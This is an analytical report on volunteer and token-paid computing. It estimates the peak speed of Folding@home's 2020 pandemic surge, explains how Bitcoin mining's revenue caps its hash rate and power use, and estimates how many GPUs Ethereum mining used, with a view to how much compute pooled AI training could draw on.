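### March and April 2020

According to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*, more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks after the project announced its first coronavirus simulations. At its peak, the project used about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores. Zimmerman and colleagues think it appealed to people because it gave them something to do when they otherwise felt helpless. The famous figure of a million devices is probably the number that had joined by then, not the number running at once, because the accompanying graph plots the cumulative number of users.

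Most of the new capacity came from Windows machines. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's statistics for 25 March, which show that Windows machines had 90 per cent of the GPUs and provided 89 per cent of the speed. Many were presumably gaming computers with suitable hardware, so their owners only had to install a program. That helps explain how the network could grow tenfold in about three weeks, much faster than anyone could have bought and installed new machines.

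The project could not expand its servers fast enough on its own to keep the volunteers' processors busy. Volunteers got error messages when they tried to open the statistics page, and a participant in the forum thread *F@H OS Stats* asked people to stop checking their points so often. Avast, Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Oracle and VMware helped to expand the servers, other companies donated storage, and particle physicists at CERN advised on handling the data.

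Work units also ran short. TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* reported that by mid-April researchers were scrambling to create more simulations. Each simulation runs on one machine at a time, so 280,000 GPUs need about 280,000 simulations in progress. Scientists must first choose a protein, build a model of it, surround it with water, let the atoms settle and test the result on a few machines. The laboratories that did this had been supplying a network at most about a tenth of the size, and for a while they could not use all the computing power the public offered. The website's count could still include machines waiting for work, because it covered any device that had returned something in the previous 50 days.

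### Why the peak is both 1.01 and 2.4 exaFLOP/s

Both figures given for the network's peak speed are estimates. Hosts contact the server only at the beginning and end of a work unit, so the project counted devices and multiplied by an assumed speed for each. The figures differ mainly because they count devices over periods of different lengths.

Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that took part during a three-day window. They assumed 3.53 teraFLOP/s for each GPU and 0.0127 for each CPU core:

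280,000 × 3.53 + 4,800,000 × 0.0127 ≈ 988,000 + 61,000 = 1,049,000 teraFLOP/s

That is 1.05 exaFLOP/s, within 4 per cent of the 1.01 they published, and GPUs account for 94 per cent of it.

The project's website used the 50-day window. Its table for 25 March listed 435,563 GPUs and 1.55 exaFLOP/s, or about 3.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU, almost the same speed as in the paper. On 13 April the project announced about 2.4 exaFLOP/s in a tweet reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). If the project was still assuming a similar speed per GPU, it must have been counting about 680,000 GPUs. The 50-day window went back to 23 February, when the surge had hardly begun, so the count included nearly everyone who had joined since, whether or not they had stayed. Only about two in five of those GPUs can have been active in the paper's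 three-day window.

Volunteers noticed the problem at the time. In a thread called *Statistics (not the usual...)*, one volunteer listed people who had dropped out, machines counted twice after a reinstallation, machines that ran for only part of the day, and very large resources added in March and soon removed. A site administrator replied that the project calculated its speed from the work units returned. The published table fits a calculation from the device count better, since assuming a single speed per core and per type of GPU reproduces its totals closely.

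The figure of 1.01 is a sensible central estimate of the network's speed but not a safe minimum, although Zimmerman and colleagues call it conservative. They probably assume too low a speed for each GPU. Before conversion to the larger unit explained below, they use 1.67 teraFLOP/s, a third of the speed of a good graphics card from 2014, though that card's speed is a theoretical peak. But they also treat every device seen in the three days as though it ran throughout, which certainly overestimates running time.

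The choice of unit affects the figures nearly as much as the measurement window. Both headline figures are in x86 FLOP/s, which estimate how many operations an ordinary processor would need for the same calculation. Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains that a GPU can compute an exponential or a square root in one operation, but the x86 count records 20 operations for the exponential and 15 for the square root. Such functions make up perhaps a tenth of the instructions, yet counting them this way roughly doubles the total. In native FLOP/s, which count the operations the GPUs actually performed, the three-day peak was about 0.5 exaFLOP/s.

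News reports compared the network with Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Summit had a theoretical peak of 200 petaFLOP/s and had reached 148.6 petaFLOP/s on the standard benchmark. To express the network's speed as a multiple of Summit's, the paper uses the theoretical peak, while journalists mostly used the benchmark result.

| Estimate for Folding@home | ExaFLOP/s | Multiple of Summit's theoretical peak | Multiple of Summit's benchmark result |
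|---|---|---|---|
| Website, 50-day count, x86 operations | 2.43 | 12 | 16 |
| Paper, 3-day count, x86 operations | 1.01 | 5 | 7 |
| 3-day count, native operations | about 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Even the last row overstates the volunteer network's performance relative to Summit's, because Summit's figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, whereas protein simulations on consumer GPUs run mostly in 32-bit. Summit's chips are about twice as fast in 32-bit, which would raise its theoretical peak to around 0.4 exaFLOP/s. By that measure, the volunteer network was somewhat ahead of Summit, but by far less than a factor of 15.

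In its April tweet, the project described Summit and Folding@home as complementary, because Summit applies thousands of GPUs at once to a short calculation, while Folding@home splits longer calculations into small pieces and spreads them around the world. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass one exaFLOP/s, can do so with about 38,000 GPUs, according to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*. Those GPUs sit in 74 cabinets and can all work on a single problem.

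The website's 2.43 exaFLOP/s is therefore useful mainly for showing how much hardware people connected at least once in seven weeks. The paper's 1.01 is better for judging how much protein simulation the network could do on a given day. The native figure of about 0.5 is the right one for comparisons with AI training, because training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which count the same in both units. Epoch AI used 2.43, nearly five times as much, when it converted the peak into a training run.

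### What the simulations produced

The volunteers generated more than 0.1 seconds of simulated time. A typical study of a single protein covers a few microseconds, and Folding@home estimated that its total was over 100,000 times as much as an ordinary simulation paper reports. The total came from 36 sets of simulations, most of them of coronavirus proteins. The most heavily simulated protein accounted for about 11 milliseconds. The spike, a far larger structure simulated with some 443,000 atoms including water, accounted for just over one millisecond.

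In the simulations, the spike opened much wider than laboratory images had shown. The opening exposed parts that looked buried in the images, which explained how antibodies could bind to them. Other large simulations of the spike had failed to capture this opening. Zimmerman and colleagues also found more than 50 cryptic pockets, which are hollows that appear only when a protein moves and where a drug molecule might lodge. Their table lists 43 in coronavirus proteins and nine in human proteins involved in the disease.

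A pocket found in a simulation gives chemists a possible place for a drug to bind, but most such leads never become medicines. The project's most practical contribution was to the COVID Moonshot, a collaboration that designed patent-free drugs against one of the virus's enzymes and had begun tests in animals by the end of 2020. The project did produce useful science, and the calculation behind it suited the network well because the researchers wanted a very large sample of short, independent events, and every extra machine added to the sample.

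### The network after the surge

The project has kept no public record of its speed over time. In March 2025 a volunteer asked for one in a forum thread, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, and learned that the best substitutes were old copies of the statistics page in the Internet Archive and charts on an outside site, Extreme Overclocking. The table collects the surviving figures from news reports, forum posts and later accounts. They all come from the project's website, which counts speed generously.

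| Date | Native petaFLOP/s | x86 petaFLOP/s | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 9 | 18 | – |
| Early March 2020 | 47 | 99 | about 28,000 |
| 20 March 2020 | 474 | 958 | about 260,000 |
| 25 March 2020 | 768 | 1,555 | 435,563 |
| 13 April 2020 | – | about 2,430 | about 680,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | 12.9 | 24.8 | about 6,400 |

Of the GPU counts, only the one for 25 March was published. The April count assumes the same speed per GPU as in March. The other three are calculated from the gap between the two speed columns, which comes entirely from GPUs because CPUs score the same in both units. At the paper's rates, each GPU adds 1.86 teraFLOP/s to the gap. This method gives 423,000 GPUs for 25 March, within 3 per cent of the published number. The jump between early March and 20 March may be slightly exaggerated, because the project changed the page's format overnight between those two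 readings and may also have changed how it counted.

HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* also gives the reading for early March 2020, which is about the same as Anderson's estimate for all volunteer computing in 2018. This similarity supports the suspicion that Folding@home made up most of his total.

By late 2025 the network's speed was about 99 per cent below its peak and three quarters below its level before the pandemic. The website's figures track the number of devices more closely than how much computing they do, because the assumed device speeds stay fixed while people's hardware improves. If most of the remaining volunteers had new graphics cards, the real loss of speed would be much smaller. However, one participant in the 2025 thread thought that many of them were using minimal older machines, and the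 number of volunteers had also fallen. Extreme Overclocking's charts show mostly 8,000 to 12,000 active users since the end of the pandemic downturn, counting anyone who finishes at least one work unit a week.

The decline also weakens Anderson's 2022 explanation of BOINC's troubles. In 2025, Folding@home was also well below its old level, despite having a single, strong name. The name may still have slowed the loss of volunteers.

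Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left, so the explanations come from volunteers who stayed. One contributor to *How is our base of folders coming along?* suspected that newcomers gave up because no quick cure appeared, or because of technical difficulties, shortages of work, worries about power costs or boredom. A regular in the 2025 thread mostly blamed the first electricity bill, which is plausible given the likely cost. Coding Horror put a gaming computer's consumption under load at about 200 watts, so running one day and night for a month would use 144 kilowatt-hours and cost about $22 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a modest donation, but people had joined to use spare capacity and may not have expected a bill. At the same rates, running the 280,000 GPUs of the peak would have cost their owners about $200,000 a day.

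In a March 2026 post on AI, Folding@home called the prediction of proteins' final shapes largely solved, thanks to programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The project now concentrates on how proteins move, which those programs have not solved. According to Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026), a team at Microsoft used the project's data to train a model that imitates its simulations with a fraction of the computing power. Such models may reduce the need for volunteers even in this work. The same post describes a chaotic year in which the US government cut some of the researchers' grants and threatened others. Although volunteers donate computing time, the project still needs money to pay the scientists who prepare the work and analyse the results.

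One surge is not enough to show how much of the growth came from the appeal of the cause and how much from everything else that happened in March 2020. People joined within days, most of the hardware was already in their homes, and the network reached its highest published speed about a month later. Folding@home now says it "briefly" built the first exaFLOP computer. An organiser who relied on a similar appeal would need to have the work and the servers ready in advance, because much of the pool could be gone before a project of several months finished.

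The surge also had little lasting effect on participation. Five years later, judging by the website's figures, the project had fewer than a quarter as many active GPUs as before the pandemic. The volunteer who listed reasons for leaving had expected some of the pandemic's recruits to become regulars, and some surely did.

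## The growth of Bitcoin mining and what limits it

At the peak of the pandemic surge, Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs drew about 56 megawatts, assuming 200 watts for each computer. In December 2025 Bitcoin miners were using about 22 gigawatts, nearly 400 times as much, according to preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Bitcoin's software pays miners for their computing with newly created coins, so the value of those coins limits how much computing the network can attract.

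### From block header to reward

Bitcoin's record of payments is a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions, and miners compete to add the next one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which combines a survey of 49 mining firms with a guide to the technology, describes the procedure. A miner picks waiting transactions, usually those offering the highest fees, and writes a short summary of the block called the header. The header holds a version number, a timestamp, the target the block must meet, the hash of the previous block, and a single hash of all the chosen transactions. It also holds a nonce, a number the miner can choose freely.

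The miner then puts the header through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Bitcoin applies it twice, and miners count the pair as one hash. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. In hexadecimal, a notation with 16 digits, the hash of "ccaf" begins with 5089 and the hash of "CCAF" with 17c7. A block is valid only if its hash, read as a number, is below the target, so the miner keeps changing the header and trying again. If the target allowed any hash beginning with 0 or 1, one guess in eight would succeed, and "CCAF" would be one of them. On 27 November 2026, about one guess in 6 × 10^23 met the actual target.

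The nonce has only 4.3 billion possible values. The Antminer S21 XP, a recent ASIC machine that makes 270 trillion guesses a second, tries them all in 16 millionths of a second. It must then change something else in the block, such as the choice of transactions, and start again.

A miner who finds a valid hash sends the block to the network. The other computers (nodes) hash the header once and compare the result with the target, which takes almost no time. They also check that the transactions are valid and that the miner has claimed the right reward, currently 3.125 new coins plus the fees. If a miner claimed 100 coins, the nodes would reject the block, and the miner would have paid for the electricity without earning anything.

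Anyone can therefore join without permission. A valid hash is evidence of work no matter who found it, so the network doesn't need to register miners, track their records or give the same job to two of them. SETI@home had to do all of these things, and even then it could only judge a result by comparing it with another host's. Bitcoin avoids the problem by using a calculation that is very hard to do but trivial to check, which is true of few useful calculations.

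### The difficulty adjustment

The target moves so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, however many machines are at work. Every node recalculates it after each run of 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 days ÷ time taken by the last 2,016 blocks

Difficulty here is the average number of guesses per block divided by 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the 2,016 blocks up to 27 November took 13.0 days, so difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion.

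Nobody counts the network's guesses directly. Analysts infer the hash rate from the difficulty and the pace of new blocks. A difficulty of 145.09 trillion and one block every 600 seconds imply

145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 guesses per second

or 1,039 exahashes per second (EH/s). Luck affects when each block arrives, so an estimate from a single day's blocks is typically off by about 8 per cent. That is one reason why published figures for the same month disagree.

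The adjustment also means that extra machines do not produce extra coins. If miners double the hash rate, they soon find the same 144 blocks a day as before, and each machine earns half as much. The extra computing makes Bitcoin more secure for its users, because an attacker who wants to rewrite the record must outpace everyone else. SETI@home, by contrast, could search twice as much data when volunteers doubled its capacity.

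### The revenue ceiling

Since miners share a fixed number of coins, it is fairly easy to work out how much computing the coins can pay for. In late November 2026 each block brought its finder 3.125 new coins and about 0.6 per cent more in fees. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026) put the price of a coin at $43,230 on the evening of 5 December. The day's revenue for all the world's miners was therefore

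144 × 3.125 × 1.0061 × $43,230 ≈ $19.6 million

Their main running cost is electricity. Suppose the average machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses (20 J/TH), slightly better than the network's likely average at the end of 2025. One terahash per second (TH/s, a trillion guesses a second) then takes 20 watts, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day. The median miner in the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which makes the daily cost 2.16 cents. Dividing revenue by cost gives the ceiling:

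$19.6 million ÷ $0.0216 ≈ 906 million TH/s, or 906 EH/s

Above that level, miners as a group would spend more on electricity than they earned. The table shows how the ceiling moves when only one input changes.

| Case | Revenue per day | Hash rate ceiling (EH/s) | Power ceiling (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of 5 December 2026 | $19.6 million | 906 | 18.1 |
| Coin price doubles | $39.1 million | 1,812 | 36.2 |
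| New coins per block halve | $9.8 million | 456 | 9.1 |
| Chips use half the energy per guess | $19.6 million | 1,812 | 18.1 |

Better chips raise the hash rate because miners get more guesses from the same electricity. They do not raise the limit on how much power miners can profitably use, because the same money still buys the same amount of electricity. Only a higher coin price, larger rewards or cheaper electricity can raise that limit. The new-coin reward halves about every four years, next in 2028, so in the long run the coin price or the fees must rise to keep the network at its present size.

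The network was above this ceiling in early December 2026. Its difficulty implied 1,039 EH/s, and the coin price had dropped by more than a quarter since the last adjustment. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reported on 6 December that miners were earning $19.04 a day per petahash per second (1,000 TH/s), the lowest figure on record. At that rate, an S21 XP broke even on electricity at 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The older S19K Pro broke even at about 3.5 cents and lost about a dollar a day at 5 cents.

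When some owners switch off their machines, the others do not benefit until the next difficulty adjustment. Until then, each remaining machine finds blocks at the same rate, and the network as a whole finds fewer. Belov expected difficulty to fall by 6.59 per cent, which would raise the S19K Pro's break-even electricity price to only about 3.7 cents. Many owners of such machines will presumably have to switch them off unless the coin price recovers or they have very cheap power.

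In better times the network stays well under the ceiling. At the end of 2024, with a coin at $93,390, new coins alone were worth $42 million a day, enough to pay for 39 gigawatts at the survey's median price. Actual consumption was probably less than half of that. Miners also have to recover the cost of their machines and find sites to run them. In the survey, 47 per cent of firms called the shortage of sites a high constraint or worse, and 45 per cent said the same of supply and delivery problems. The network therefore takes years to grow towards the ceiling. After a crash, the ceiling falls below the power used by the machines that miners bought in the good years.

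### From processors to purpose-built chips

Bitcoin's early miners used the ordinary processors in their own computers, the same kind of hardware that SETI@home used. By October 2010 some had switched to graphics cards, which can make many guesses at once. Miners then tried programmable chips called FPGAs. The first ASICs, chips built only for hashing, spread in 2013, and the hash rate grew more than 430-fold that year.

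| Date | Guesses per second | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 8 × 10^6 | CPUs |
| End of 2010 | 1.2 × 10^11 | GPUs taking over from CPUs |
| End of 2011 | 8.9 × 10^12 | GPUs |
| End of 2012 | 2.3 × 10^13 | GPUs and FPGAs |
| End of 2013 | 1.0 × 10^16 | Early ASICs |
| End of 2016 | 2.4 × 10^18 (2.4 EH/s) | ASICs |
| End of 2018 | 41 EH/s | ASICs |
| End of 2020 | 143 EH/s | ASICs |
| End of 2021 | 168 EH/s | ASICs |
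| End of 2022 | 253 EH/s | ASICs |
| End of 2023 | 501 EH/s | ASICs |
| End of 2024 | 796 EH/s | ASICs |
| Late October 2025 | 1,116 EH/s | ASICs |
| Mid-June 2026 | 894 EH/s | ASICs |
| Late November 2026 | 1,039 EH/s | ASICs |

The figures up to 2024 are seven-day averages from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and the last three are calculated from the difficulty.

Over the whole period the hash rate grew about 130 trillion-fold, far more than the network's power use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Blockchain Network Sustainability Index* puts the network's total consumption from January 2009 to July 2010 at 4.74 megawatt-hours, an average of about 360 watts, which is less than two gaming computers use. At 20 J/TH, the network of late November 2026 would draw about 21 gigawatts. Very roughly, power grew 60 million-fold and guesses per unit of energy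 grew two million-fold. Most of the gain in efficiency came from replacing general-purpose chips with ASICs and then shrinking the ASICs' circuits, from a 130-nanometre manufacturing process to a 3-nanometre one by 2024.

The more recent split is better documented. In June 2024 the surveyed fleet used 28.2 J/TH, 24 per cent less than a year before, and the whole network consumed electricity at a rate of 138 terawatt-hours a year, 17 per cent more than a year before. These rates are equivalent to about 13.5 gigawatts in mid-2023 and 15.7 in mid-2024. By December 2025 the network was using about 190 terawatt-hours a year, or 21.7 gigawatts, and the hash rate was about 1,050 EH/s, which implies about 21 J/TH. So in two and a half years the hash rate nearly tripled, while power use rose by only about 60 per cent. Growth in hash rate therefore greatly overstates growth in the hardware and energy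 committed to mining.

These power figures are estimates, because nobody meters the world's mining sites. The Cambridge index is a model that infers consumption from the hash rate, the machines on the market and which of them would be profitable to run. Neumueller (2023), who leads the work, announced a revision after finding that the index had at times been too high. According to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*, the old model estimated 104 terawatt-hours for 2021 and had not kept up with improvements in mining hardware. The figures for 2024 and 2025 instead rely on the surveys, which cover about half of the network's hash rate and may miss older machines in places where few firms reply.

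### China's ban

In May and June 2021 the Chinese authorities shut down Bitcoin mining in China, then the largest mining country. As a result, mining difficulty, which is recorded in Bitcoin's public ledger, fell 45 per cent, from 25.0 trillion in mid-May to 13.7 trillion in mid-July.

The recovery was quick for an industry that had lost so many of its sites. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), difficulty took 253 days to regain its earlier high, which means it recovered in January 2022. The hash rate at the end of 2021 was 18 per cent higher than a year earlier. The machines and the revenue had survived the ban. As difficulty fell, miners elsewhere earned almost twice as many coins per machine, so Chinese owners had a strong incentive to ship their equipment to them or move abroad with it.

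A single government, China's, removed nearly half of the network's computing power within weeks, because mining sites draw too much electricity to hide easily. But it could not reduce the worldwide total for long while mining remained profitable and other countries had power to sell. Some mining seems to have continued in China, though the reports cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance disagree about how much.

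### The 2024 halving

The reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 new coins in April 2024. If nothing else had changed, the ceiling would have halved too. But the hash rate rose from about 501 EH/s at the end of 2023 to around 557 in June 2024 and 796 by the end of that year.

The coin price explains much of the difference. It rose from about $42,000 to $93,390 over the year, so the new coins in a block were worth about $264,000 at the beginning and $292,000 at the end. The hash rate grew by far more than that 11 per cent, partly because machines became more efficient and the network was still below its ceiling. Miners had also known the date of the halving for years. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked them in mid-2024 to predict the hash rate at the end of the year, their median answer was 750 EH/s, only 6 per cent too low. The halving is a poor test of the ceiling because the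 rise in price offset the cut in new coins.

### Mining companies and AI hosting

From 2025, AI developers competed for the electricity that Bitcoin miners used. Mining companies already had the land, grid connections and power contracts that AI developers were short of. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf signed AI data-centre contracts worth billions of dollars, including $26.6 billion for Hut 8 alone. Shares in a group of mining companies gained 56 per cent in early 2026, while Bitcoin lost 17 per cent.

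Mining shrank over the same period. Difficulty reached a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 and had fallen by a fifth by mid-June 2026. On 7 November 2026, 374 days after the record, it had still not recovered. EconoTimes describes this as the longest such gap in Bitcoin's history, longer than the one after the 2011 crash and much longer than the one after China's ban.

Mining would probably have contracted even without any AI contracts, because the price of a coin fell from about $110,000 when difficulty peaked to $81,287 a year later. Survey evidence also suggests that AI has taken little of the miners' power so far. Alexander Neumueller told the conference covered by TheEnergyMag that only about 10 per cent of surveyed miners had given any power to AI or similar computing. More than 40 per cent of the rest were definitely exploring it, but he warned that exploring it was not the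 same as committing to it. The hash rate also recovered for a while. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) put its 30-day average in late October at nearly 1,100 EH/s, about 13 per cent above July, even as companies kept moving resources to AI.

Conversion is slow because the two kinds of site have little in common beyond the grid connection. Mining machines run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, so their owners can switch them off when electricity is expensive. The surveyed firms cut their use by 888 gigawatt-hours this way in 2023. AI servers need better cooling, fast networks, a reliable supply and far more capital, and some mining sites lack the fibre or water for them. The miners named capital as the biggest obstacle. A company that converts a site also has to remove its mining machines and buy or host GPUs. The result is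 an ordinary AI data centre, run by one operator for one or a few customers.

AI hosting may limit mining more in the future. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance judged that high-performance computing, which includes AI, brings in much more revenue per unit of electricity than mining, though at a much higher capital cost. At the prices of 6 December 2026, an S21 XP mining machine earned about $59 for each megawatt-hour it used. If AI companies will pay more than that per megawatt-hour for a site, after the cost of rebuilding it, miners will have to move to sites AI companies don't want.

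### Who owns the machines

Bitcoin's rules still let anyone mine, but they don't ensure that mining is profitable. At the earnings Belov reported, a gaming computer that made ten billion guesses a second would earn about seven cents a year. Running it continuously at 200 watts would cost about $263 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. ASICs completely displaced the spare capacity of home computers, and competition from miners with cheap industrial electricity then drove out most people who ran ASICs at home.

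The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey had 48 per cent of the network's hash rate in June 2024. Their power capacity was 7.3 gigawatts and averaged about 150 megawatts each, although a firm may spread its machines over several sites. Two fifths were listed on a stock exchange. Bitcoin has somewhere between four and nine million machines, if most are between the S19K Pro and the S21 XP in speed, but a fairly small number of companies own a large part of them.

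The firms reported that 75.4 per cent of their mining was in the United States and 7.1 per cent in Canada, with Paraguay, Norway and Kazakhstan next. The American figure is certainly too high for the world as a whole, because American companies were much more willing to answer. Another estimate that the Centre cites puts the United States at 36 per cent. Russia, China and Ethiopia probably have more mining than the survey found. The network's own data cannot show where miners are, because they connect through intermediaries that may be on another continent.

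Those intermediaries are mining pools. An S21 XP mining alone in late November 2026 would have found a block about once every 73 years, so its owner joins a pool. The pool's server sends each member the outline of a block and sets a target that is easier to meet than the network's. A hash that meets this easier target is called a share. It usually doesn't win the block, but finding one takes a certain number of guesses on average, so shares are evidence of the work a member has done. The pool pays members according to their shares and keeps a fee. This lets strangers earn a steady income from mining even though blocks are found at random, and the pool can check their work with as little computation as the network uses to check a block.

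Mining pools are more concentrated than machine ownership. In the second half of 2024, Foundry had 35.8 per cent of the hash rate, Antpool 19.5, ViaBTC 13.5 and F2Pool 9.4, a combined 78 per cent. In July 2026, CHIP Online's *Bitcoin ağındaki enerji kaybı İsviçre ile yarışıyor* (2026) still described an industry dominated by three pools. These shares overstate how much hardware any one company controls, because a pool does not own its members' machines and members can switch pools in minutes. But the pool usually decides which transactions go into a block, so a few operators could refuse to process someone's payments, or come under government pressure to do so.

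The supply of chips is the tightest bottleneck. Anyone can join the network without permission, but it depends on three manufacturers for its machines. Bitmain made 82 per cent of the machines used by the surveyed firms, and Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan together made over 99 per cent.

### What the payments attracted

Bitcoin's size encourages advocates of pooled AI training. Long (2024) noted in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. From this, Long argued that a network that pays its participants can gather about a hundred times as much computing as any company, and could train larger models.

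The 2022 figure comes from an estimate of 150 terawatt-hours, give or take 50. It looks high, since the Cambridge data imply only about 118 in mid-2023, when the network was much bigger. The ratio has also shrunk. Colossus 2, the largest AI site in late 2026, has 1.25 gigawatts of computing hardware, and Bitcoin used about 17 times as much power. That is still a lot for a network without an owner or a head office. Long is right that payment brought in gigawatts of hardware and new miners to replace those who left, which appeals to volunteers never did.

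Bitcoin mining grew because its rewards led people to build new capacity. Hardly any of the 20 or so gigawatts is used by equipment that people had already bought for some other purpose. Over more than a decade, companies ordered millions of single-purpose machines, found cheap power and put up buildings for them. Bitcoin is therefore good evidence that a token can finance industrial plant, but no evidence that gigawatts of idle home computers are available to recruit. Ethereum, whose miners used ordinary GPUs, is a better guide to that.

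Bitcoin's payments to miners would be hard to copy. More than 99 per cent of miners' revenue in November 2026 was newly created coins and the rest was fees from users, so the network's budget hardly depends on anyone buying its output. Long proposes paying contributors to a training run with shares in the finished model, which would be worth something only if the model attracted paying users.

A budget in coins is also unreliable. The price fell by 47 per cent between 29 October and 5 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026) reported that attention had turned to whether AI could threaten the coin's cryptography. Miners can respond to such a fall by switching off their older machines. The difficulty adjustment then brings the network back to a block every ten minutes, but a training run that lost the same share of its machines would take longer.

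## GPU networks paid in tokens, from Ethereum mining to compute marketplaces

From July 2015 to September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid miners for proof of work much as Bitcoin does. Its hash function gave purpose-built chips so little advantage that most miners used ordinary graphics cards, which can also train neural networks. At the peak in May 2022, miners were probably running about 20 million of these cards.

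### A hash function limited by memory

Bitcoin's hash uses simple operations on a small amount of data, so a chip designer can build those operations directly into circuits. *EIP-1057*, a proposal to change Ethereum's mining, says this can make an ASIC about 1,000 times as efficient as a general-purpose chip. Ethereum's developers wanted to keep that advantage as small as possible, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, the description of an early design. They also wanted even a modest computer to be able to check a block.

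Their final hash function, Ethash, makes the miner fetch data from a table of several gigabytes. The card hashes the block header and the nonce, and the result determines which table entry it reads first. The card mixes that entry into its running result, which determines the next entry. As Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* explains, each guess takes 64 of these reads, and each read must finish before the next can start. The card then hashes the result once more and compares it with the target.

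The table is too big for a processor's own fast memory, so every read goes out to the separate memory chips on the card. Each read fetches 128 bytes, so one guess moves 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The RX 590, a mid-range AMD card from 2018, made 27.31 million guesses a second (MH/s) according to *Green NFTs* (2022). It was therefore reading

27.31 × 10^6 × 8,192 ≈ 224 gigabytes per second

Mining used nearly 90 per cent of the card's maximum memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s, while the arithmetic circuits that matter for AI were mostly idle. A chip built for mining needs the same kind of memory, so it can save only on the rest of the card. EIP-1057 puts the chip's advantage over a graphics card at about twofold.

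Some manufacturers sold Ethereum ASICs anyway. The proposal to replace Ethereum's hash function, which was never adopted, suggests that ASICs made up as much as 40 per cent of the network, but its supporters had a reason to stress the threat. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), updated after mining ended, describes a network that ran mainly on GPUs, with some ASICs from two makers.

### Estimating the number of cards

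McDonald estimates that Ethereum's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022. He starts from the network's hash rate, divides by the efficiency of the cards, and adds overheads for power supplies, other components, cooling and losses in the grid. Running the calculation backwards gives the hash rate. His overheads multiply the cards' own consumption by 1.33, and his trend line puts their efficiency that month at about 0.465 MH/s per watt:

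3.3 × 10^9 W ÷ 1.33 × 0.465 ≈ 1.15 × 10^9 MH/s

The number of cards depends on how fast a typical card was, so the table covers an older card and a newer one. The arithmetic speeds are the manufacturers' rated peaks, and 60 MH/s is a round figure for a well-tuned RTX 3070.

| Typical card | MH/s per card | Cards needed | Rated 32-bit peak per card (teraFLOP/s) | Peak of the whole pool (exaFLOP/s) |
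|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 590 (2018) | 27.31 | 42 million | 7.1 | 300 |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 (2020) | 60 | 19 million | 20.3 | 390 |

Power use gives a similar estimate. The median card in McDonald's benchmarks drew 109 watts, which implies about 23 million cards. Even if every card had been one of the fastest models, at about 100 MH/s, the network would have needed 11.5 million. These counts assume no ASICs. If ASICs supplied 40 per cent of the hash rate, the estimate of 23 million falls to 14 million. A range of 10 to 40 million seems safe, with 20 million as a middle figure.

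The total in FLOP/s is less uncertain than the number of cards. Cards that hash faster also tend to do more arithmetic, so overestimating the number of cards tends to mean underestimating the FLOP/s of each one, and the two errors partly cancel. Allowing for ASICs, the pool's rated peak was probably between 200 and 400 exaFLOP/s.

Ethereum had 20 million GPUs, about 70 times the 280,000 that Folding@home had in its best three days. The native estimate of 0.5 exaFLOP/s for Folding@home works out to only 1.67 teraFLOP/s per GPU, well below the rated peak of most of these cards. At that rate, Ethereum's GPUs would have delivered about 33 exaFLOP/s. At 30 per cent of a combined peak of 300 exaFLOP/s, a level of utilisation that a data centre might achieve, they would have completed 10^27 FLOP in about 130 days. By raw arithmetic alone, token payments once assembled enough GPUs for a training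 run at the late-2026 frontier.

### Who owned them

Many Ethereum miners had a single GPU, but together they did little of the mining. McDonald examined about 70,000 active machines a day at the mining pool Nanopool in late 2021. Machines running below 100 MH/s, which mostly had one GPU, were 31 per cent of the total but supplied 3 per cent of the hash rate. Machines above 350 MH/s, typically with about six GPUs, supplied 74 per cent.

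If Nanopool was typical, roughly 600,000 GPUs were in single-card machines at the 2022 peak. That is about twice Folding@home's peak, so payment did recruit a lot of spare gaming hardware. But most of the pool was cards that people had bought to mine.

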